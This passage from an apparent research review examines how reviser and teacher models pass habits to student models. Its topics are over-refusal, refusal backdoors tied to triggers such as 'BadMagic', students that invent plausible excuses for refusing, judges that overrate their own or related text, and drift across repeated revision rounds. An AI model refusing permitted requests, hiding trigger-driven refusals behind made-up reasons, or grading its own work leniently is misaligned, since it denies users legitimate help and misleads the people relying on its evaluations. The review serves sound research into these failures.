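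Chacón Menke and Phan prompt the reviser for a format close to the one in the first row. A student could therefore learn to over-refuse from revisions that follow the prompt perfectly, even if the reviser is not especially cautious.

The simplest way to clean a dataset is to search for stock phrases and delete the answers that contain them, but Mansurov and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They trained students on the outputs of teachers that refused with one fixed sentence. A search for that sentence found no refusals by any student because the students had reworded it, but a judge model found that one student refused 85.5% of the relevant requests. Searching for a general phrase such as "I'm sorry" caught more refusals, but missed those without the phrase and flagged answers that weren't refusals. The judge matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers, so a model is a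 much better filter than a phrase list.

Deleting whole answers can also leave gaps in the training data. If a reviser declines every question about children's medicine and a filter removes those refusals, the student still has no example of a good answer to a worried parent. Kim and Kim instead had a model cut the stock sentence and keep the rest, which preserves at least the explanation.

### Over-refusal in students of cautious teachers

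XSTest and OR-Bench are the standard tests of over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes OR-Bench as 80,000 harmless requests that look toxic, in ten categories. Current models differ widely in what they decline. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models for negative verdicts on real companies and institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The models' answer rates ranged from 3.7% to 58.8%. The researchers had picked requests that Anthropic's Opus 5 sometimes declined, so these rates don't show how often models answer ordinary requests, but the spread suggests that two revisers could differ greatly in caution.

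A model's refusal rate in conversation may understate its caution as a reviser. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt set a legal context, and that claims of legal authority could make this worse. Revisers often work under prompts about safety and ethics, which might have a similar effect.

Few studies apply these tests to students of a teacher known to be overcautious, and the closest ones train students on the teacher's fresh answers or probabilities, not its revisions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that students of a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The same students too rarely refused questions about events after their training data ended, where admitting ignorance would have been safer. If they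 had simply learned to be cautious, they should have refused more on both tests.

*SafeSteer* (2026) made a teacher model deliberately overcautious by altering its internal activations until it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The teacher's student still showed no over-refusal on the same instructions. But the student trained on its own answers, guided by the teacher's probabilities, and never had to copy text the teacher had written, so the result may not hold for a student trained on the teacher's revisions.

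Tang and Yen offer another reason not to treat caution as a single trait. Their harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers passed on different attitudes to risk in workplace decisions, but had no consistent effect on refusals. After training on ordinary science and reasoning answers from any of the three Qwen teachers, Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled between 41% and 49% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 34%, while Granite fulfilled between 22% and 25%, down from 33%. The direction of the change depended on the student, not on the teacher's attitude to harm. The test was unlikely to detect inherited refusal habits in any case, because the teachers all fulfilled between 29% and 31% of the requests.

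### Refusals tied to a trigger

Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", one of two five-digit numbers, or the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the request. The teachers then refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered requests. Students trained on 3,000 of a teacher's outputs, which were either answers to general questions or lists of numbers. Some students learned from the sampled text alone, and others from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

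The students trained on text refused no more triggered requests than untrained models. Those trained on probabilities refused an average of 31% when the outputs were answers and 10% when they were numbers. A Gemma student whose teacher had the common-word trigger had the highest rate, 85.5%. These words turn up in ordinary questions, so the teacher's probabilities could reflect some of its habit of refusing even when the teacher answered normally. Most of the figures come from single training runs, but the gap between students trained on text and those trained on probabilities is large and appears in both model families.

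The loss functions help explain the gap. Training on text uses the SFT loss, which counts only the token that the teacher sampled. If T is the teacher's probability for a token and π is the student's, training on probabilities minimizes this sum over the possible tokens at each position:

−Σ T(token) · log π(token)

The two losses are the same when averaged over unlimited samples, but they can differ a great deal with limited data. Suppose the habit raises a teacher's chance of beginning a refusal on ordinary requests from 0.1% to 0.2%. Among 3,000 sampled answers, that means about six refusals instead of three, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, the raised figure is part of its training target at the start of all 3,000 answers.

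Some students that learned from probabilities also invented reasons for refusing. One was asked for a database query with "BadMagic" inserted in the request, and replied that the word wasn't valid in the query language. Another was asked for the best countries to visit, with the number 19152 inserted, and treated the number as a year that might be a mistake. A person reviewing these replies could easily take them for sensible checks on the user's input.

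A student trained only on text gets much less information about the habit, because when the trigger is absent, the teacher writes almost exactly what an unaltered model would. In this case, the theorem on shared starting points guarantees almost no pull toward the teacher.

Hidden preferences can pass through text because they act on every answer, without a condition of this kind. A teacher's preference for dolphins is present in every paraphrase it writes and can shift its choice of words even in sentences about microscopes. Tang and Yen found that their two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of positions in ordinary answers, often on words as plain as "how" and "hold". Each difference is tiny, but the pattern repeats across thousands of answers. A general weakening of refusal also acts on every answer, which may be why it partly reached König and colleagues'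 student models through harmless text.

Even a constant habit can be too weak to pass from a teacher model to its students. Mansurov and colleagues' Qwen teachers refused 4% to 5.5% of requests even without a trigger, but same-size students trained on their text refused only about 1%.

A reviser's over-caution probably falls between these extremes. Like a triggered refusal, it depends on the subject, but its triggers are common topics such as medicines, weapons and crime. Safety pipelines choose prompts about these topics, so an overcautious reviser would produce many overcautious revisions, giving the student many examples to learn from. A narrower habit, such as refusing to discuss one politician, would probably not reach the student unless that politician came up in the prompts.

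## Self-preference in revisers and judges

Many pipelines use a model to judge revisions as well as write them, and use its judgments to choose the student's training text. A judge that favors its own writing would put more of that writing into the training data. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text higher than equally good text by others. It is hard to measure, mainly because it is hard to establish that two texts are equally good.

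Suppose a judge compares its own summaries with someone else's and picks its own 70% of the time. This may be self-preference, or its summaries may be better, which would justify the choice. The judge may favor any text from its developer's models, which is family preference. If a person wrote the other summaries, it may favor model-written text in general. The remedy depends on the explanation, because replacing the judge with an unrelated model would address self-preference and family preference but not a preference for model-written text that all models share.

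### Where a judge's verdicts matter

A revision pipeline may have a model decide whether a draft needs work, whether to accept a proposed revision, and which of several revisions to keep. Constitutional AI's first stage accepted every revision automatically, while *R2-Write* lets a judge reject them.

A model that overrates its own draft will leave faults in it, and the prompt's wording may affect the rating more than who wrote the draft does. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Because the list fixed the wording, no judge could recognize its own style. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. That gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's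 choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and those labeled "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them. A critique prompt that tells a reviser the draft is its own might make it more lenient. But the difference is under half a point, and rating a list of story elements is quite different from deciding whether an answer needs rewriting.

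*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. The tasks had simple requirements, such as including a certain word or avoiding commas, so software could confirm that a draft broke a requirement and a proposed edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model judged the edit in a new conversation. Across 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the experiment detected no self-preference.

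The comparison is weaker than it looks because the other models varied greatly in strictness. Writers from all four model families rejected 14% to 18% of edits, while the models they were compared with rejected 9% to 44%. Still, the writers accepted about 85% of the corrections, and 38 of their 39 stated reasons for rejection concerned a fault in the edit. One writer objected that adding a required name had spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the software could not detect. The experiment used mid-tier models and requirements that involve little taste. A reviser that has to accept a change of tone or argument might behave differently.

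A judge's self-preference in choosing among revisions would have a modest effect unless it were strong. Suppose two equally good revisers rewrite every draft, and one of them also picks the winners, choosing its own revisions 60% of the time. If 40% of its revisions and 20% of the other's advise consulting a professional, an unbiased judge would put that advice in 30% of the data, and this judge would put it in 32%. Using only the first reviser would put it in 40%, so the choice of reviser matters more here than the judge's bias. If one reviser writes all the candidates, the judge can't favor one author over another, but it could still favor the candidates in which that reviser's style is strongest.

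### *Pride and Prejudice*

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of models that score their own revisions. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model then listed the errors in its translation, scored it from −25 to 0 (perfect), and revised it, for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the earlier version only if the model gave it a higher score. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus an outside score, which usually came from software that compares a translation with a reference.

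For Yoruba, a person also scored 50 translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds:

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

None of the three had measurably improved its translations, according to the person's scores. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation was about four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the person scored it −11. Two revisions later, GPT-4 had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic". The person still scored the translation −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

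All three models' translations did score higher over successive rounds when software rated their fluency and ease of understanding. The models had been asked to correct translation errors but had mostly polished the English. In a separate task, which required a text to include about 30 given concepts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 stopped improving after the fifth round, and their own estimates of progress were much higher than the real gains.

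These results don't show self-preference in the strict sense, because a model that overrates every translation would also overrate its own. In a further experiment that comes closer, the researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase a separate system's translations in their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. After paraphrasing, all three models' scores rose relative to the outside scores, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as better.

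The acceptance rule also inflates scores even when the judge is impartial. Any judge makes errors, and a pipeline that keeps a version only when its score rises will collect versions that the judge happened to overrate. The study also found that LLaMA2-7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32 of its own translations instead of scoring a single one. Some of that increase would occur with any imperfect judge, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

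Accurate outside feedback made revision work much better. When a separate model that had seen the reference translation marked the errors without correcting them, all three models' translations improved. GPT-4's version of the mouse sentence rose to −1 on the person's scale, so GPT-4 could evidently fix the sentence once it knew where the errors were. Model size also helped. The largest LLaMA2 model's self-bias leveled off after the fifth round, while the two smaller models' self-bias kept growing.

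### What the 2026 measurements controlled for

Most earlier studies counted a vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this confuses partiality with uncertainty. A judge that got a problem wrong may also be unable to tell which solution is right, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time. They therefore repeated each comparison with another model's losing answer in place of the judge's. If s(a, b) is the probability that the judge votes for a over b, their measure is

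s(judge's losing answer, winning answer) − s(another model's losing answer, winning answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, the second term accounted for 89.6% of what the earlier methods had counted as self-preference. The rest was concentrated in some judges, mostly larger ones:

| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own losing answer | Difference from another model's losing answer, in points |
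|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Choosing between news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU, a general knowledge test | 65.4% | +23.3 |

The figures in the last two rows come from only 20 and 58 questions, because strong models give few wrong answers. Even so, an excess of 20 points is large, so the 89.6% doesn't show that self-preference is negligible in every judge.

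Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, much as a critic checks a draft against principles. Their measure is a ratio:

(share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

A lenient judge passes more failures regardless of who wrote the text, so leniency alone leaves the ratio at 1. On programming problems, where software determined which tests the code had failed, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct, and gpt-oss-120b's was 6. On simple instructions, only two judges had ratios significantly above 1.

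Because GPT-5's own failures might have been harder to spot than other models', the researchers grouped the code by how accurately all 12 judges had graded it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group where it had failures to judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points too many out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency. A small Gemma model gave itself almost 11 too many, while the two Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others. The correct verdicts in this test came from a vote among five models, which may have their own biases.

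A high ratio on programming problems can occur without favoritism. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code may misread it the same way when it grades the code, and grouping problems by average difficulty doesn't remove an error specific to one model. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting some comparisons to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results. The cause makes little practical difference to a revision pipeline, because a reviser that treats 1900 as a leap year will probably approve a revision that gives 29 days to February 1900, whether or not it favors its own text.

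The October 2026 reanalysis reached the most negative result. In an earlier study by Laurito and colleagues, five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between these and descriptions by people. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and fitted the formula

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ·[i = j]

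Here y(i, j) is how often judge j chose writer i's text over a person's, and μ is an overall average. The term a(i) is how much writer i's text appeals to every judge, and b(j) is how much judge j favors model-written text. The bracket equals 1 when the writer and judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is a judge's extra preference for its own text.

The estimate of γ, the same-model premium, was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tested the estimate by rearranging which judge counted as the "same model" for each writer. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave a premium at least as large, so the estimate could easily be due to chance. The preference that the models shared was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

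This design would very probably have detected a 5-point premium but could have missed a 3-point one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

The three studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Żatuchin's judges chose between acceptable descriptions of the same item, with no known error to overlook, while the other two studies looked at answers that had failed or lost. The strongest signs of self-preference also came from models newer or larger than most of Żatuchin's. But Żatuchin controlled for how much a writer's text appeals to every judge, and Roytburg and colleagues did not. A strong model's wrong answers may be unusually convincing to all judges, including itself, which would look like self-preference in the table above.

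Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure can mistake a generally popular answer for self-preference. If every judge tended to pick LongCat's answers, LongCat would get a positive score even if it favored them no more than other judges did. Still, the scores vary enough that a developer would have to test a particular model rather than assume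 it favors its own answers.

### How preference leakage works

A judge can also favor text from a model trained on the judge's own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave the resulting inflation of scores its name. This inflation matters more for carry-over than self-preference does, because it affects the scores of the finished student rather than those of the revisions.

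In one experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 30,000 prompts from scratch, and a separate copy of a pretrained student was trained on each teacher's answers. The students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The three teachers judged these answers, comparing two students' answers at a time.

Let W(i, j) be the percentage of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j judges. The preference leakage score for teachers i and j is

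½ · { [W(i, i) − A(i)] / A(i) + [W(j, j) − A(j)] / A(j) }

where A(i) is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and A(j) is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). Each half of the formula measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average over the two judges.

These win rates are invented:

| Judge | Student of teacher 1 wins | Student of teacher 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
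| Teacher 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Teacher 2 | 50% | 50% |

The first student's average is 60 and the second's is 40, so the score is

½ · (10/60 + 10/40) = ½ · (0.167 + 0.25) = 0.208, or 20.8%

That is close to the 20-point difference between the judges on the same answers. If both judges gave the first student 60%, the score would be zero, so a student doesn't raise the score just by being better. But the score can't show whether teacher 1 is overrating its student, teacher 2 is overrating its own, or both are.

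### How large the leakage was

These are the published scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. The researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
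| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The 23.6% baseline used in much of the paper comes from one pair of teachers and one student model. The three pairs that include Gemini all score above 10%, and two of the other three are close to zero. Human judgments on a sample of 100 questions showed that Gemini had the strongest bias toward its own students and Llama the weakest. A developer using a different judge could find a large effect or none.

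Using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Writer of the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

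In the second row, a Mistral model learned from a teacher's answers and then wrote the answers that trained a new Mistral model. The teacher still favored this second-generation student almost as strongly. A developer could unknowingly create the same situation by using a commercial model to judge text revised by an open model that was trained on the commercial model's text.

Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which it disappeared. It was generally greater in smaller student models and on questions without a definite answer.

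The average score was only 5.2% with DPO, but that result is weak evidence about training on revisions, where leakage could well be higher. In that experiment, the students first trained on human-written answers, and the teachers then chose between existing answers without writing any. When a developer uses DPO on drafts and revisions, the reviser writes every chosen answer, so the student would get much more of the reviser's style than these students got from their teachers' choices.

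### What the judges respond to

Recognition did not seem to explain why the judges favored their students. When Li and colleagues asked a judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its text, it was right 41% to 53% of the time, and when it had to pick its student's answer from a pair, it was right 30% to 52% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of the three students wrote a new answer 82.4% of the time. The students' writing therefore had patterns that were easy to detect, and these could affect a judge's verdict even if the judge couldn't say where an answer came from.

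To find out which features mattered, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| What the rewrite removed | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style, such as tone and sentence rhythm | 9.0% | 14.6% |
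| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style cut the first pair's score by nearly half but the second pair's by less than a quarter. The rest of each score could come from other surface features, since each rewrite targeted only one kind, or from the points each teacher had taught its student to make. The first pair's results suggest that a judge's own habits can influence its verdicts when they appear in another model's writing.

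A judge's self-preference is hard to correct. The researchers collected comparisons in which people had chosen the better answer and one of the two answers came from a model trained on GPT-4's text. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. The difference was 17.8 at first. It was 18.3 after warning the judge against self-preference, 18.7 after paraphrasing, and 20.7 after applying a single overall correction. Asking the judge to reason before deciding lowered it to 15.6. Only contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on similar comparisons and adjusts each verdict to account for it, lowered it substantially, to 7.3. That method needs an extra set of comparisons that resemble the developer's own task.

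### When the judge is related to the reviser

A judge related to the reviser may count habits carried over from the reviser as quality. Suppose a developer trains one student on drafts and another on revisions, then has the reviser judge which student answers better. The student trained on revisions has picked up the reviser's tone and formatting, and it wins 60% of the comparisons. With an unrelated judge, it wins 52%. Using the reviser as judge makes the revisions look much more useful than they were, and the student may score better the more unrequested habits it has picked up.

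Self-preference could have affected the results of both the sycophancy project with Qwen2.5-72B and *Open Character Training*, because the judge in each had also written training answers for the students. The judges assessed a specific trait rather than overall quality, so the results are not necessarily wrong, but an unrelated judge would have made them more convincing.

A related judge can also mislead a developer who is choosing between revisers. It would tend to favor the student trained on data from the reviser it most resembles, and the developer might conclude that this reviser produces better data. Adding a second judge from another family wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since models from different families also tend to favor model-written text. Two unrelated judges could agree that a student had improved when people would have preferred its plainer earlier answers.

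The evidence that leakage changes public rankings is weak. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT-generated text, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena. This difference is small, comes from only three models, and could easily be caused by the leaderboards using different questions.

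### Whether a student inherits self-preference

A student trained on a reviser's text might come to favor that reviser's writing when it judges. Xu and colleagues left open how bias changes when one model has trained on another's output, and Li and colleagues never used their students as judges. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, students' verdicts shifted a few points toward their teachers' model families, but a change in judging skill could also explain the shift.

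A student model could plausibly come to favor its reviser's writing when it acts as a judge. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. SFT trains the student to predict the reviser's text, so the student would tend to favor that text and its own, which resembles it. On this account, the student could develop the preference by learning the reviser's style and scoring predictable text higher, without any self-preference passing from the reviser.

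In a proper test, researchers would give the same drafts to two revisers, train a student on each set of revisions, and have both students judge new text by both revisers. They would need to match that text for quality and check that neither student had become a worse judge in general. No one appears to have published such an experiment, even with answers written from scratch instead of revised.

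When a judge sees which model wrote each answer, the identity it claims could bias its judgment separately from any preference for the text. *LLM See, LLM Do* and the leakage experiments dealt with preferences for text, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested preferences for names by having models assign positive and negative words to themselves or a rival. When GPT-4o was told it was Gemini, it assigned every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT in three of four versions of the test. Its preference evidently followed the identity in the prompt. A student that has learned to call itself Claude might likewise favor answers labeled as Claude's, even if another model revised the student's training data.

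## Repeated rounds of revision

In most of the experiments so far, a reviser or teacher acted once and a student trained once. Real pipelines often repeat the process, and a habit too weak to notice after one round could build up over several. The same reviser can rewrite an answer several times before any training, as in Constitutional AI's four revisions per prompt. A developer can also use each trained student to revise the next batch, so the reviser changes with every generation. Models can also train on public text that people have polished with a model, and the developer usually doesn't know which models revised it.

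### A simple model of convergence

Suppose a reviser rewrites a large set of answers over and over. Let p(n) be the share of answers that advise consulting a professional after n rounds, and r the share at which the reviser's own habits would settle. If each round covers a fraction a of the remaining distance, then

p(n+1) = (1 − a)·p(n) + a·r

A reviser that left half of the answers alone and wrote the other half afresh would have a = 0.5. With p(0) = 10% and r = 60%, the first three rounds give

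- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35%
- 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 47.5%
- 0.5 × 47.5 + 0.5 × 60 = 53.75%

The gap to 60% halves with each round. Drafts that started at 90% would fall to 75%, 67.5% and 63.75%, approaching the same 60%. In general, p(n) = r + (1 − a)ⁿ·(p(0) − r), so the original drafts matter less with each round.

The formula assumes that a and r stay constant, that the pull depends only on the current rate, and that no judge rejects any revisions. r is the reviser's rate under the revision prompt, not in ordinary conversation.

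If each round's student becomes the next reviser, r moves too. The table compares a fixed reviser with two kinds of student, each of which revises the same answers again after training on them:

| Reviser after the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original reviser | 35% | 47.5% | 53.75% | 60% |
| A student that matches its training text | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
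| A student that exceeds its training text by 5 points | 35% | 37.5% | 40% | Keeps rising toward 100% |

A student that matches its training text has learned a blend of the drafter's and the reviser's habits, so it doesn't tend to push the text further. But if the student exaggerates those habits even slightly, the text keeps shifting with each round instead of settling. This could happen in practice, since some students in *LLM See, LLM Do* wrote much longer answers than their teachers did.

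### Chains of rewrites

Experiments that pass text from model to model, with no training in between, come closest to a fixed reviser. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. Six models took part, and each chain used one model and one instruction: to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For toxicity, positive tone, reading difficulty and length, the researchers fitted

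value after 50 steps = I + s · starting value

This is the convergence formula with s in place of 1 − a and a whole chain instead of one round. When s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains settle at I/(1 − s). Every combination of model, instruction and property had such a settling point. Fitting a straight line makes that result easier to get, but settling points estimated from only the first ten steps agreed reasonably well with the texts at step 50.

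Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero with every model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini lengthened them. Repeated revision therefore seems to pull texts toward some endpoints that all revisers share and others that depend on the model. This pull was weakest for "rephrase" and strongest for "continue", which suggests that a narrow revision prompt keeps it small.

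With the two Llama models, tone ended up in two separate clusters, which the simple formula can't describe with a single r. Comparing revisers on a single revision, as is usual, could also lead a developer to pick the wrong one for a longer process. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but Llama's were much less toxic after nine.

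Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tracked how wording changed over 15 rounds of paraphrasing. The text usually ended up alternating between two versions. One human-written sentence said that the filibuster stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini had changed this to "dominating the minority" by round 7, changed it to "overpowering the minority" in round 8, and returned to "dominating" in round 9. On a scale where 1 means identical, paraphrases two rounds apart had an average similarity of 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Polishing and clarifying produced the same kind of cycle.

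The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between four models during a chain, so alternating revisers doesn't necessarily cancel the habits they share. The method exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round. Choosing one at random weakened the cycle.

These results matter for Constitutional AI, where the first of the four revisions removed most of the harmful content. If the reviser nearly completes the instructed change in one round but keeps altering the style, later rounds will add mostly its own habits. This is an inference, though Xu and colleagues saw something similar when models polished translations for ten rounds without correcting them.

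### When each student teaches the next

The nearest theory for students that become revisers is iterated learning, which researchers developed to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner starts with a prior P₀(h), which assigns a probability to each hypothesis h about how to write. After seeing data d, it updates these probabilities:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P₀(h)

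The learner then chooses a hypothesis and uses it to write the data for the next learner. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the classic result that a chain of such learners converges on the prior they share.

This holds for learners that choose hypotheses in proportion to their probabilities. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, analyzed learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis, and found that the chain then concentrates on a single favored hypothesis. Suppose the prior gives 55% to plain openings and 45% to compliments. Over a long chain, proportional learners would use plain openings 55% of the time, while learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis would tend to end up using only plain openings. If a filter rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles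 on a favored one among those that remain.

The prior is the learners' own, so if a developer starts every student from the same base model, a long chain should drift toward whatever that base model learns most readily, and the first reviser's habits should fade. If the same model revises every round, the text moves toward that reviser's habits instead. But fine-tuning only loosely resembles this kind of learning, so the prediction needs testing.

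*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran a test using fresh text rather than revisions. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages and a new copy of the same base model trained on them. The paper measured, among other things, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.41 when the chain started from natural text and 0.52 when it started from artificially regular text. By the tenth generation the scores were 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting text made little difference by then, as the theory predicts. However, both scores rose until the third generation and then fell, which the convergence formula can't produce with a fixed r.

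Keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model rated highest held the final score at 0.48, while keeping a random 70% did no better than keeping everything. Guo and colleagues suggest that quality filtering also explains why Constitutional AI works where plain self-training degrades. That seems doubtful for Constitutional AI's first stage, which accepted every revision and trained a student only once.

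### Model collapse

The same experiment shows model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train on their own output. The rarest quarter of the sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived.

Sampling alone can cause such losses. If a model uses a phrase in one answer out of 10,000 and writes 10,000 answers, there is about a 37% chance that the phrase never appears, leaving the next model no example to learn from. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) names two other causes, the limits on what a model can represent and the imperfections of training.

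Collapse can happen without any bias, because a phrase can disappear if by chance it doesn't come up. Convergence pulls the text toward the reviser's habits, and can make something rare common. In the worked example, advice to consult a professional spreads from 10% of answers toward 60%, and nothing has to disappear. Collapse and convergence can also happen together, as they did in van Nuenen's rewritten stories.

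A cure for collapse can even cause convergence. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that retrain on their own output after a fixed judge has rejected some of it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the estimate moves toward the judge's own idea of the right answer. If θₖ is the estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the judge's idea, then for some ρ between 0 and 1,

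expected ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · expected ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

The gap shrinks by a constant factor each round, as in the convergence formula, and the noise vanishes if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Without the judge, more data can limit the noise, but nothing shifts the estimate consistently in any direction.

In tests by Yi and colleagues, an image model that started with only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with a good judge and deteriorated badly without one. In a simulation with a biased judge, the estimates converged on the judge's values instead of the true ones. When the bias is mild, the early rounds bring real improvement and the harm appears only later. The judge in these tests only selected data, whereas a reviser writes it, so a reviser's bias could well have a stronger effect, but Yi and colleagues didn't test that.

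*Constitution or Collapse?* reports a different kind of collapse. The final Llama 3-8B model was safer but less helpful, and it sometimes ended its answers by repeatedly thanking the user and wishing them a great day. The author, Xue Zhang, traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned from them to repeat things at the end of an answer, and it came to repeat whole sentences as well.

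The model trained on its revisions only once, and the paper doesn't measure loss of rare content. If Zhang's explanation is right, this result is closer to carry-over, since no principle asked for emojis and the student changed in a way that doesn't quite resemble the reviser. Zhang based the explanation on inspecting the data and did not train a comparison student on cleaned revisions. Zhang also suggests that the original 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem because of its size, but did not test other sizes.

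### Whether original data prevents the damage

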